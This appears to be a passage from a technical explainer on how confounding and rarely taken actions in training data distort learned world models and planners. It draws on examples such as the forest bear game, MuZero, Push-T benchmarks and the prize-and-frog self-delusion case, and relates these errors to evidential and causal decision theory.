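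Setting the actions at random avoids this. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) trained several forward models on simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. At each step, with probability 0.5, the simulator set one randomly chosen variable to a random value. Nothing hidden could influence these actions, so ordinary models could learn their effects without any special causal components. Once all the models correctly represented which variable an action sets, building the do-operator into a model added little. A model with a separate mechanism for each variable still predicted more accurately than the ordinary ones, but only because it learned the dynamics better.

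Researchers often assume that the conditional and interventional distributions are equal. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives a test of when a planner can trust a video model, based on the model's error and on how well the data cover the planner's choices. The test relies on the same assumption, so its guarantee does not extend to data with a confounder.

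In MuZero, the first action of a search normally meets the condition, because in the training games the policy chose the corresponding action after seeing the same observations that the representation function encodes. But the policy chose the second action in those games after seeing the next screen, which the model does not receive. This does no harm in a deterministic game, because the earlier screens and the first action determine what the next screen shows. If chance plays a part, the next screen is a confounder. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives MuZero as its example of a partial model, which is a world model that neither receives nor generates all the observations the policy used.

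### A teddy bear or a grizzly

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, by Danilo Rezende, Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind, demonstrates the failure with a small game. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. It sees which one it has met, then either hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug only the teddy, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

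Now train a partial model on past visits. It receives the sequence "visit, then hug" and predicts the reward, but it never receives the bear. Suppose the agent's past choices were right with probability q, whichever bear it met. Among the visits that ended in a hug, the share with a teddy was

P(teddy | visit, hug) = 0.5q / [0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)] = q

so the model's value for the sequence is

V(visit, hug) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−0.5) = 1.5q − 0.5

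The model's value for the sequence exceeds the 0.6 for staying at home once q is above 1.1 / 1.5, or about 0.73. With q = 0.7, the model values the sequence at 0.55, and the agent stays at home. With q = 0.9, which means past behaviour was better, the model values the sequence at 0.85, and the agent chooses the worse plan of going to the forest, where no policy earns more than 0.5.

The past visits earned less than the model predicts. A policy that is right with probability q averages 0.75q − 0.25 in the forest, half of the model's value for "visit, then hug". The model's value is twice as high because it leaves out the visits on which the agent ran away, which were mostly meetings with the grizzly. The planner can choose "hug" on every visit, so it compares staying at home with a forest in which the bear is nearly always a teddy.

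If something outside the agent fixed both actions in advance, the bear would be a teddy half the time, so the interventional prediction for the sequence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. This underestimates the forest's value, because the real agent sees the bear before it decides. To get the correct value of 0.5, the search has to intervene on the policy, which can respond to the bear, rather than on a fixed sequence of actions.

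The arithmetic behind this mistake is the same as in the evidential calculation for the kitten, with the bear in place of the parasite. Whether that makes the agent an evidential decision theorist is a separate question. Rezende's team also gives a medical example: a model could learn that leaving hospital makes people healthier, because doctors discharge patients who have recovered.

### Experiments with the forest, Pac-Man and a maze

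To separate this error from ordinary learning error, Rezende and colleagues first calculated exactly what a perfectly trained model would predict. They generated 500 random policies for the forest and found the best plan under the model each policy would produce. The better the policy, the more the uncorrected model overestimated the forest's value. With poor policies, its estimates were too low and made improvements hard to find. When they added the option of staying at home, the uncorrected model's values varied between policies and tended to be too high, and its best plan was to enter the forest. Under their corrected model, the best plan was always to stay at home, with a value of 0.6.

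Random exploration reduces the error, but the agent needs a lot of it. If the agent chooses randomly between hugging and running with probability ε, and otherwise takes the right action, then q = 1 − ε/2 and the model's value for "visit, then hug" is 1 − 0.75ε. The agent stays at home only when ε exceeds 0.53, so more than half of its choices in the forest would have to be random. In the team's calculation, the value likewise starts at 1 without exploration and falls to the value under a purely random policy as ε approaches 1.

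In one test of models trained by gradient descent, the data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and, once there, acted correctly with probability 0.9. The team then trained a new policy entirely on experience simulated by each model. Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the uncorrected model had a predicted reward above 0.6 but received less than 0.6. The policy trained in the corrected model received the optimal 0.6, and its predicted reward was accurate.

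A second test used expectimax, a search that alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over chance events. It searched three levels deep, through a decision, a chance event and another decision. Expectimax consistently went to the forest with the uncorrected model but solved the task with every other model tested. The search procedure was the same throughout, so the difference in behaviour came from what the models had learned.

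The problem also appeared in MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts that wasn't designed to produce it. The team trained all the models on games played by a single policy, so that differences in exploration could not affect the comparison. Both expectimax and a MuZero-style tree search scored visibly lower with the uncorrected model. With the corrected model, the tree search played much better than the policy that supplied the data.

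The last environment was a T-shaped 3D maze in which food appears at random on the left or the right. The agent learns to walk towards the food. Rezende's team gave each model the first three frames of an episode, which don't show where the food is, and the actions the agent then took. The corrected model generated food at the end of about half of its imagined episodes, matching the even odds. The uncorrected model generated it much more often. In the training data, the agent could see the food and walked towards it, so the food was wherever the agent went. The test measured only the model's predictions and involved no planner.

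### Why MuZero suffers less

MuZero did surprisingly well in these random environments even with the uncorrected model. Rezende and colleagues inspected its search trees to find out why.

Much of the protection comes from the value network. After the single action "visit", it estimates the average return that followed past visits, and no confounder distorts this estimate. In the forest game the estimate is 0.75q − 0.25, which is always below 0.6, so the search is unlikely to go further down that branch. The error doesn't appear until the next step, when the model receives "hug".

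The average kept by the search then retains some of the correct estimate. If q = 0.75, the correct value for "visit" is 0.3125 and the biased value for "visit, then hug" is 0.625. The first simulation through "visit" records 0.3125. If every later one continues with "hug" and records 0.625, the average passes 0.6 only on the thirteenth simulation. With better data, at q = 0.9, it passes 0.6 on the second. A longer search gives the correct estimate less weight, so in this case extra computation makes the plan worse.

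The policy prior can help too. It is trained to predict the agent's next action without seeing the bear, so for a skilled agent the prior for "hug" is close to the probability of a teddy. If grizzlies are more common, the prior is higher for running away, and the search seldom tries the sequence with the inflated value. The team's MuZero experiment used a teddy probability of 0.55, which makes the prior slightly higher for hugging. The best forest policy there earns 0.55, which is still less than staying at home earns.

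Adding chance nodes to the tree also reduced the harm, even though the uncorrected model ignored their outcomes. The extra branches made the search shallower, so it relied more on the value network's estimate after the first action. All of these protections make the search less likely to act on the model's prediction for "visit, then hug", but none of them changes that prediction.

### Giving the model the intended action

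The repair relies on the programmer being able to record what happens inside an artificial agent between seeing and acting, which is rarely possible with people. In the simplest version, the programmer records the intended action z, which the policy chose before the code added exploration noise. The method has three steps.

1. While the agent gathers data, the policy sees everything, including the bear, and picks z. The code carries out z with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes an action at random. It stores both z and the executed action a.
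2. In training, the model learns the probability of each intention, P(z | x), and the outcome given the intention and the executed action, P(y | x, z, a).
3. In planning, the search treats z as a chance event. It branches over the possible intentions, weights them by P(z | x), and chooses an action separately for each.

To predict the effect of a fixed action, the search averages over the intentions:

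P(y | x, do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z, a)

This formula is called backdoor adjustment and, like the do-operator, comes from Pearl. The "backdoor" is the indirect path from the action back to the bear and then to the reward. Among visits with the same intention, only random noise determines whether the agent hugged or ran. That noise is independent of the bear, so the visits within each intention form a small randomised experiment.

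In the forest, suppose the intentions are right with probability q. Each intention comes up half the time. When the agent intends to hug, the bear is a teddy with probability q, so hugging is worth 1.5q − 0.5. When it intends to run, the bear is a teddy with probability 1 − q, so hugging is worth 1 − 1.5q. Hugging regardless of the intention is worth the average of the two, which is 0.25 for every q, as the interventional calculation requires. The search can do better by letting its choice depend on the intention:

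| Share of right intentions, q | Average reward of that policy in the forest | Uncorrected value of "visit, then hug" | Corrected value of the best forest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The table assumes that exploration noise is rare enough to leave the averages almost unchanged. At q = 0, every intention is wrong, and the best plan is to do the opposite of what the policy intends. At q = 0.5, the intention carries no information about the bear, and the best plan is to hug whatever the policy intends. In the last three rows, the best plan is to do what the policy intends. No corrected value exceeds 0.5, so the agent always stays at home.

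The formula fails without exploration noise. If the agent always does what it intends, the data contain no case in which it meant to run and hugged instead, so the model has no basis for predicting what would happen in one. The forest and MiniPacman experiments added noise to just 1% of actions. The maze agent had no fixed noise, and z was its vector of action probabilities. Late in training, its policy became nearly deterministic, and the corrected model also began to generate too much food.

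Other variables can replace the intended action if the agent's observations influence its action only through them. The agent's whole internal state meets this condition but is hard to predict. A model that generates every observation in full also avoids the error, but takes a lot of computation. Stochastic MuZero, which samples chance outcomes, should avoid it to the extent that those outcomes capture what the policy will see before its next move. This adjustment is harder to apply to data collected by others. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) does so by assuming that the data record enough of the confounders to block the backdoor. This assumption can fail because, for example, a log of a skipper's headings doesn't usually include what the skipper felt.

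The repair changes both the model, which gets z as a new input, and the search, which has to average over z. Averaging alone would not correct the prediction, because an uncorrected model does not take z as an input and would return the same number for "visit, then hug" whichever intention the search had drawn.

### Training on paired simulator runs

With a simulator, one can intervene directly. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, published in September, save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and run it forward twice. One run begins with an action a and the other with a reference action, such as doing nothing. All else is equal, so any difference between the two futures is an effect of the action. Besides the usual loss for predicting what happens next, the model gets a loss for the difference:

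‖(ẑ^a − ẑ^ref) − (z^a − z^ref)‖²

Here z^a and z^ref are the encoded futures after the two actions, and the hats mark predictions. If a hidden factor contributes the same amount to both futures, it cancels out.

Resani and Shi compared this with a control model that trained on both runs as separate examples, without the loss for the difference. They took a trained LeWorldModel and trained it further on 10,000 pairs from Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The extra loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4%, measured in the model's own encoding. In a version with natural sequences of expert actions, it reduced the error in the block's predicted movement by 13.5%.

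In CausalWorld, a simulation of a robot finger pushing a block, models trained from scratch with the extra loss had about 20% lower error in predicted effects when the test changed the block's mass and friction, but 51–53% higher error in predicting what actually happened next. When the team instead trained a model in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with the extra loss, the error in predicting what happened next changed by between −4% and +2%, and the error in predicted effects still fell by 13% under changed physics.

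These figures do not measure how much confounding the method removes, because the control model had also seen the interventions. The closest test of confounding kept the physics the same but reversed a visual cue that had correlated with the outcome in training. In that test, the error in predicted effects fell by only 3.9% on average, and it fell in only two of three versions of the benchmark.

A model can predict accurately and still have this problem, as Resani and Shi showed with an artificial system. The system had four objects that affected one another in a ring, plus three irrelevant variables that correlated strongly with the action during training. They gave one model a component that had to route each action to a single variable, and in every test case it chose an irrelevant one. When they also trained that component on which object had responded first in the paired runs, it chose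 the right object in 99.95% of cases. The model with the lowest prediction error had no such component and did not represent where the action entered the system.

Better predictions of effects have not yet led to better decisions. Adding the paired training to an existing LeWorldModel planner left its success rate within 3 percentage points of the original. The method also requires a simulator that can restore an exact state, and two runs for each training pair. With a real robot, no two trials start from exactly the same state or meet the same random disturbances.

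*MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that showed a robot lifting a milk carton cleanly when the real attempt had failed, and attributes the error to training data made up mostly of successes. This resembles the forest error, though a shortage of failures can produce it without any confounder. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reduces this kind of optimism by executing altered actions on robots and training on the verified outcomes. However, using the repaired model to choose the best of several candidate actions brought no statistically established benefit, so the improved predictions don't establish improved control.

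### Language-model agents made of modules

Many language-model agents work through separate services. A shopping agent, for instance, might update a payment in one system and arrange a delivery in another. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai 2027; conference paper released October 2026) argues that an agent can learn from its logs that a shipment follows a payment update and still predict the wrong result when it changes the payment itself. A hidden factor may have caused both the logged payment update and the shipment.

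Their first theorem puts a lower limit on the resulting error. Let f(x, a) be the best possible predictor of the next state under squared error, trained on the logs. When the agent sets the action, the predictor's expected squared error is at least

E[ ‖E[y | x, do(a)] − f(x, a)‖² ]

When an agent intervenes, the expected squared error of predicting with the conditional mean f is the squared distance between f and the interventional mean, plus the unpredictable variation in the outcome. More logged data only brings a learned predictor closer to f, so the gap between the two means remains.

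When Song and Cai raised the strength of the hidden factor from 0 to 1 in a simulated system, the mean squared error of the model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.309. The error of a model given the true causal graph stayed near 0.040. The gap widened when the models had to predict further ahead. It narrowed by about half when the observations gave more information about the hidden factor, as would be expected from the screening-off condition. Errors can also pass from one module to the next, but the gap did not grow steadily with the depth of the chain. It was 3.392 at depth 1, 3.314 at depth 6 and 4.239 at depth 8.

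For real agents they propose CausalCompose, which looks for cases where an action in one module regularly precedes a response in another. It builds a graph from these links, and uses the graph to predict consequences and to block actions whose prerequisites are missing. It raised success rates compared with an agent that predicted from observed sequences:

| Tasks | No world model | Observed sequences | True causal graph supplied | CausalCompose |
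|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 41.8% | 37.3% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| τ-bench, retail | 38.1% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.2% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 39.1% |

The table is weak evidence that confounding held the other agents back. In ALFWorld, agents given the true causal graph did barely better than agents with no world model, and in the airline tasks they did worse than agents that used observed sequences. In another τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised success from 45% to 75% with the same graph. CausalCompose also checks prerequisites and gives the agent feedback after each action, which could help even in a system without hidden causes.

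CausalCompose also treats the agent's past actions as though they were interventions. It checks that the response recurs in the same direction and after the same delay, but a correlation would also pass this check if a hidden factor regularly caused both the action and the response. The intended action in the forest game avoids this problem because random noise controlled by the programmer determines whether the agent carries it out.

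## Predictions for actions that are rare in the training data

The forest model's error came from a confounder. If the behaviour policy almost never took an action, the data may not determine the model's prediction for that action, even if there is no confounder and the model's input includes everything relevant.

The KL part of the training loss shows why. If π(a | x) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action a given the input x, this part is

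Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π(a | x) · KL(P(· | x, a) ‖ M(· | x, a))

The training loss weights each action's error by how often the behaviour policy took that action. If π(a | x) = 0, the error for a has no weight, so every possible prediction for a fits the data equally well. The network still returns a number, which depends on its architecture, its initial weights and what it learned from other actions and situations. Planners routinely use such numbers because they compare the behaviour policy's usual choice with actions that policy did not take.

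### Models that ignore the action

Suppose a network learns from recordings of expert drivers, who always brake at a red light. It can ignore which pedal the driver pressed and still predict perfectly that the car will stop. If a planner then uses the network to evaluate accelerating at a red light, the network may again predict that the car will stop.

Nam and colleagues express this in an equation. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true dynamics of the environment. Averaging over the behaviour policy gives the transitions that appear in the recordings:

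T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s) da

Where the expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can fit the recordings with

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s)

The action appears on the left but does not affect the right. If the environment and the expert are both deterministic, such a model has zero training error.

A planner using this model gets the same P_a for every action, so all its options tie. The student made the same mistake when he used one probability of passing whether or not he studied. Neither EDT nor CDT recommends using the same probability for every action when the action affects the outcome.

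More recordings of the same expert do not rule out this solution. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much the actions in a dataset reveal about what happens next:

I(A; S′ | S) = E[KL(p(· | s, a) ‖ p_π(· | s))]

Here p(· | s, a) is the true distribution of the next state, and p_π(· | s) is its average over the policy's actions. The paper proves that seeing the action cannot improve any model's predictions by more than this quantity, as long as the actions come from the same policy. For example, if two actions always lead to different states and the policy picks each half the time, the quantity is 1 bit. If the policy picks one of them 99% of the time, it is 0.08 bits. The theorem does not cover actions that the policy would not choose, and a network might still generalise to those correctly.

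### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

AnyGoal tests whether networks generalise in this way. Nam and colleagues trained models on expert runs of four base tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T), inserting a peg, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They then tested the models on eight variants with different goals. The physics stays the same, and statistical checks confirm that each part of the state and each action lies within the range seen in training, so only the combinations are unfamiliar.

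In Push-T, an expert that is far from the block moves towards it. In the Avoid-T variant, the agent must go to a corner without touching the block, which takes only ordinary movement in two dimensions. Stack-T and Anti-goal require pushing the block into a new position or away from the old target. The table gives the success rates of models trained only on Push-T, all with the same planner.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T | Anti-goal |
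|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 14.0 |
| IRASim | 5.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| True states, LeWorldModel-style predictor | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| True states, DINO-WM-style predictor | 92.0 | 99.3 | 67.3 | 80.7 |
| True states, DriftWorld-style predictor | 89.3 | 99.3 | 54.0 | 76.0 |

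The first three models predict encoded states, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate images. The Sensorimotor World Model closely resembles LeWorldModel, but it is also trained to infer the action from two consecutive encodings. This extra training probably helps explain why it was the only image-based model to keep its success rate on Avoid-T. On Stack-T, however, its success rate fell further than LeWorldModel's.

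The last three rows come from predictors that received the positions and angles of the objects instead of images. They had little trouble with Avoid-T, so the expert runs contained enough information to learn free movement. Most of the image-based models failed to extract that information in a reusable form. When the new goal required contact with an object, the predictors given positions and angles got worse too. They succeeded in 71–74% of runs at inserting a peg, but only 17–25% at extracting one. A hidden confounder is unlikely to explain this drop, because these predictors received the relevant physical state directly.

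Changing the goal did not always lower success rates. DINO-WM's rose from 60% on the original cube task to 89% on a variant where the arm moves without handling the cube, while LeWorldModel's fell from 31% to 7%. Both agents used the same planner, so how well they handled unfamiliar combinations depended heavily on their networks.

Nam and colleagues tested directly whether LeWorldModel ignores the action. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the prediction changed. It changed less in the regions where the expert's goal left little choice of action. The equation predicts this pattern, although a small change is not always an error.

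### Predicted success after failing actions

A model that predicts what a successful expert would have achieved will tend to show success, as with the milk carton in *MiraBench*. *World Models Dream of Success* measured this tendency by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and executing the altered actions to see which failed.

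On 484 confirmed failures in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot tasks, a model trained further on the official data still predicted success about 80% of the time. It valued successful actions only 0.003 higher on average than failing ones, and was no better than chance at telling them apart. Four models that also trained on executed failures predicted success for 30–43% of the failing actions, and the best of them had a value gap of 0.282. On a physical robot arm, the share of failures for which the model predicted an outcome closer to success fell from 90% to 33%.

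A lower rate of predicted success can also mean that a model predicts failure more often for successful and failed runs alike. The best LIBERO-Goal model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%. On another set of tasks, it predicted success for 2.5% of failures but predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. A planner needs the model's predictions to differ between actions, and training improved this difference most when the data contained different actions from the same starting point. With the number of failures matched, altered demonstrations produced a difference of 0.124, compared with 0.014 for failures collected by running the robot's own policy.

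Other teams have found the same tendency. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on expert data did worse on other actions, sometimes generating movements that did not match the commands. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. Further training on alternative actions reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *WorldFailBench* (2026) changed the scene instead of the action, and 95.2% of the models' responses understated how much the robot's success rate changed.

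Adding the same amount to every V(a) leaves the ranking unchanged, so a world model can overestimate values without misleading a planner. The video model in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) consistently overestimated success rates, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.982 with the true rates across robot policies. The ranking gets worse when the model overestimates bad options more than good ones. In *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*, Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on human demonstrations alone and another on demonstrations plus runs by policies of varying skill. The added runs raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.505 to 0.847 on the task of placing a nut on a rod, but only from 0.856 to 0.879 on the easier task of lifting a cube.

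### How poor coverage leads to poor decisions

A convincing prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Kim and colleagues show a case in which one model's sharp video of a robot arm reaching its target led the planner to choose a bad action. The planner chose the best action available when it used another model, even though that model's video was blurred and ghosted.

Their test of when to trust a model starts from a limit on regret, the expected utility that the agent loses by not taking the best action:

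Regret(π) ≤ ε · ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)]

Here ε is the model's error on the training distribution, π is the planner's policy and π* is the best one. The last term is the difference between the model's predicted utilities for the best action a* and for the planner's policy. The weight α_π(x, a) is the planner's probability of taking action a divided by the behaviour policy's. If the planner always takes an action that the behaviour policy took 1% of the time, the weight is 100, so regret can be large even when the model's average error is small. If the behaviour policy never took the action, the weight is not finite and the formula gives no limit on regret.

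In a simulation of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Kim and colleagues also train models with extra weight on rare actions, which helps if the data contain a few examples, but otherwise someone has to execute the action and record what happens.

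Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, tried to get more from the existing data. They took a recorded transition and checked which action, according to the model, best explained the recorded result. Often a nearby action fitted better than the one actually taken, even though executing it in the simulator ended further from that result. A planner given that result as its goal would therefore prefer the wrong action.

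Their remedy adds a term to the training loss. Let E(a) be the squared distance between the prediction for action a and the recorded next state. For each recorded action, the code takes one step in the direction that reduces E fastest, which gives an alternative â. The extra loss is

max(0, average of [E(a) − E(â)])

with the average taken over a batch of transitions. The model incurs a penalty when the alternatives fit better on average than the actions that really occurred.

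The added term raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 81.0% to 83.2% on Push-T and from 67.0% to 72.0% on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm. The largest gain was on a strict version of the two-room task, where the Sensorimotor World Model improved from 82.0% to 95.8%. The method assumes that the recorded action should explain its result at least as well as nearby actions do. It adds no observations of what other actions would have done, and it searches only close to the recorded action.

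### Actions with probability zero

Decision theory has a version of this problem, because EDT's conditional probability, P(o and a) / P(a), becomes 0/0 if the agent is certain not to take a. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore states Richard Jeffrey's formula, on which EDT rests, only for propositions with a probability above zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take.

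A world model learned from a table of counts has the same gap, because its estimate for an action that nobody has tried is also 0/0. The data contain no conditional frequency for a network to match. There may still be a fact about what the action would do, and therefore an interventional probability, but it can't be determined from the data. An agent with suitable prior beliefs can still have a reasonable expectation about an untried action. In a trained network, the tendency to generalise in one way rather than another acts as a prior.

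A wrong prediction about an action can keep an agent from taking it, so the prediction is never corrected. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its expectation for taking the $10 can be anything, including $0. If that expectation is $0, it takes the $5, which confirms its certainty. The online post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* notes that the conditional expectation is correct as soon as the agent gives the $10 any probability, however small. The post constructs a version of EDT that uses the limit of such small probabilities, and proves that this version takes the $10.

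An agent that keeps training on its own experience can have a similar problem. When its model overestimates an action, the agent tries it and records the disappointing result, but the agent may avoid an action that the model underestimates and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

A small probability of error does not solve the problem if the cause of the errors also affects the outcome. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The conditional expectation for going right is then defined, but it is confounded because it describes what happens to a damaged agent.

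### What random exploration supplies and costs

Random exploration gives every action a positive probability, and choosing actions at random does not bias the predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that random exploration ensures that the records eventually cover the whole dynamics of the environment. *Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

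Random exploration collects data on rare actions slowly. If the agent has k possible actions and acts at random with probability ε, each action has a probability of at least ε/k. With ten actions and an ε of 1%, collecting 100 examples of the rarest action in one state can take 100,000 visits to that state. The agent also has to take actions that it expects to be worse, and some of these could damage a real robot. And from exploration the agent learns only what follows an action that nobody could foresee, which matters in Newcomb's problem.

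Bateman and colleagues compared ways of collecting training data. In a small simulated maze, random actions worked best when episodes could start anywhere, but much less well from a fixed start. In Push-T, adding random runs to 3,000 expert episodes did not reliably improve predictions of how the agent itself would move. Their own method rewards the agent for reaching results that reveal which action it took, and for visiting states that the data cover poorly. When the test actions came from a weak learned policy, a model trained on the 3,000 expert episodes plus 500 collected this way predicted the agent's movements about as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

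The gain was smaller for the block. In a longer test in which a policy pushed the block away from its target, the model with 500 targeted episodes correctly predicted 20% of the block's pixels, while the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes correctly predicted 28%.

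## Telling a model error from evidential reasoning

A network trained on recorded actions and outcomes learns P(o | a), and EDT maximises expected utility under P(o | a), so a planner using such a network seems to be an EDT agent. The forest model's error also comes from the same arithmetic that EDT uses to value petting the kitten.

However, P means different things in the two formulas. In EDT it is the agent's degree of belief when it chooses, given everything it knows, whereas in the network it approximates a frequency among the behaviour policy's choices. Past visitors to the forest saw the bear before they hugged it. A planner that decides on hugging before it sets out has not seen the bear. If it took this into account, it would put the chance of a teddy at 50%, and an EDT agent with that belief would stay at home.

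EDT and CDT both work with whatever beliefs an agent has, including false ones, so the agent's mistake in going to the forest is no evidence for one theory over the other. A CDT agent that believed hugging a grizzly turns it into a teddy would give P(o | do(a)) the values that the network gives P(o | a), and it would go to the forest too. The label "evidential" is informative only if the correlation holds for the agent's own choices.

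### Whether the prediction comes true

This suggests testing whether the prediction comes true on average when the agent acts on it, though this test is proposed here and not taken from the literature. The average should include every time the agent acted because of the prediction, even if it later dropped the plan.

In the forest, when past choices were right 90% of the time, the model predicts 0.85. This prediction fails, because an agent that then hugs whatever it meets earns 0.25 on average, and one that looks at the bear first earns at most 0.5. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the conditional prediction for taking one box is $900,000. Agents who act on it do average that amount, provided the predictor forecasts them as well as it forecast earlier players. Similarly, an agent that cooperates because it expects its copy to cooperate is correct.

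For a single action, the difference between the conditional and interventional predictions splits into two parts:

P_data(o | a) − P(o | do(a)) = [P_data(o | a) − P_new(o | a)] + [P_new(o | a) − P(o | do(a))]

P_data is the frequency in the training data, and P_new is the frequency when the agent acts on the prediction. The interventional probability uses the training distribution of the hidden factors. The first bracket is the model's error about the new agent. The second is a non-causal correlation that holds for the agent's own choices. EDT and CDT differ only in how they treat the second bracket.

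Model error and a real correlation can both be present. Suppose a predictor was right about 90% of earlier players, half of whom took one box, but is right about only 60% of a new planner's choices. The probability of the million given one box is then 0.9 under P_data and 0.6 under P_new, while the interventional probability is 0.5. P_data exceeds the interventional probability by 0.4, of which 0.3 is model error and 0.1 is a real correlation.

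An agent can pass the test without being evidential. A good chess model's predictions also come true, and causal and evidential decision theory agree in chess. The test also does not show which theory is correct. Oesterheld points out that causal theorists accept ordinary conditioning as the best estimate of the result once an act is done, and object only to choosing by it. The greater average wealth of one-boxers does not show which theory is correct either, because, as Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

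The philosophical paper *Egan and Agents* proposes a different test for when EDT misleads, which is to hold fixed a feature that is correlated with the action but not caused by it. This test would flag both the bear in the forest and the forecast in Newcomb's problem, so it does not distinguish a model error from a correlation that holds for the agent itself.

### The prize and the frog

A simple example of such an error has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a record of actions and observations. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows which box holds it always opens that one. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't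 include how the expert knew which to open.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the model watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

This is a correct inference about the expert. When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. If it then conditions on its own action as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

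Treating the action as an intervention replaces the expert's probabilities with those of a chooser who doesn't know θ. The probability q of picking box 1 is then the same wherever the prize is, and it cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The probability of finding the prize is therefore 1 when computed by conditioning and ½ when computed by intervening. A model that opens boxes without knowing θ finds the prize half the time.

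Ortega's model has no planner, since it copies the expert by sampling from its own predictions. But a planner that used these predictions would pay almost the full value of the prize for a chance to open either box.

As with Yu's hidden coin toss, the records alone don't reveal the error. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning would be correct if the action came first and determined where the prize was. A predictor that foresees the choice and places the prize accordingly would also produce these records.

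| Why the opened box held the prize | Chance of the prize, from the records | How often a new agent finds it | Interventional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert knew where it was | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Opening a box puts the prize there | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A perfect predictor put it there in advance | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The last row assumes that the predictor can also foresee what the new agent will do. In that row, the interventional prediction is the one that turns out false. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, never from the actions themselves. Their derivation assumes that an agent that doesn't know θ chooses independently of θ, and a predictor breaks this assumption without telling the agent anything. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held a similar view about people, that a person's present choice gives that person no evidence about the past.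 According to Weirich's (2015) review, Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a defence of EDT, raises strong objections to Ramsey's view.

Self-delusion can also persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by only 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The model's probability for arm 3 therefore rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the probability falls to 8%.

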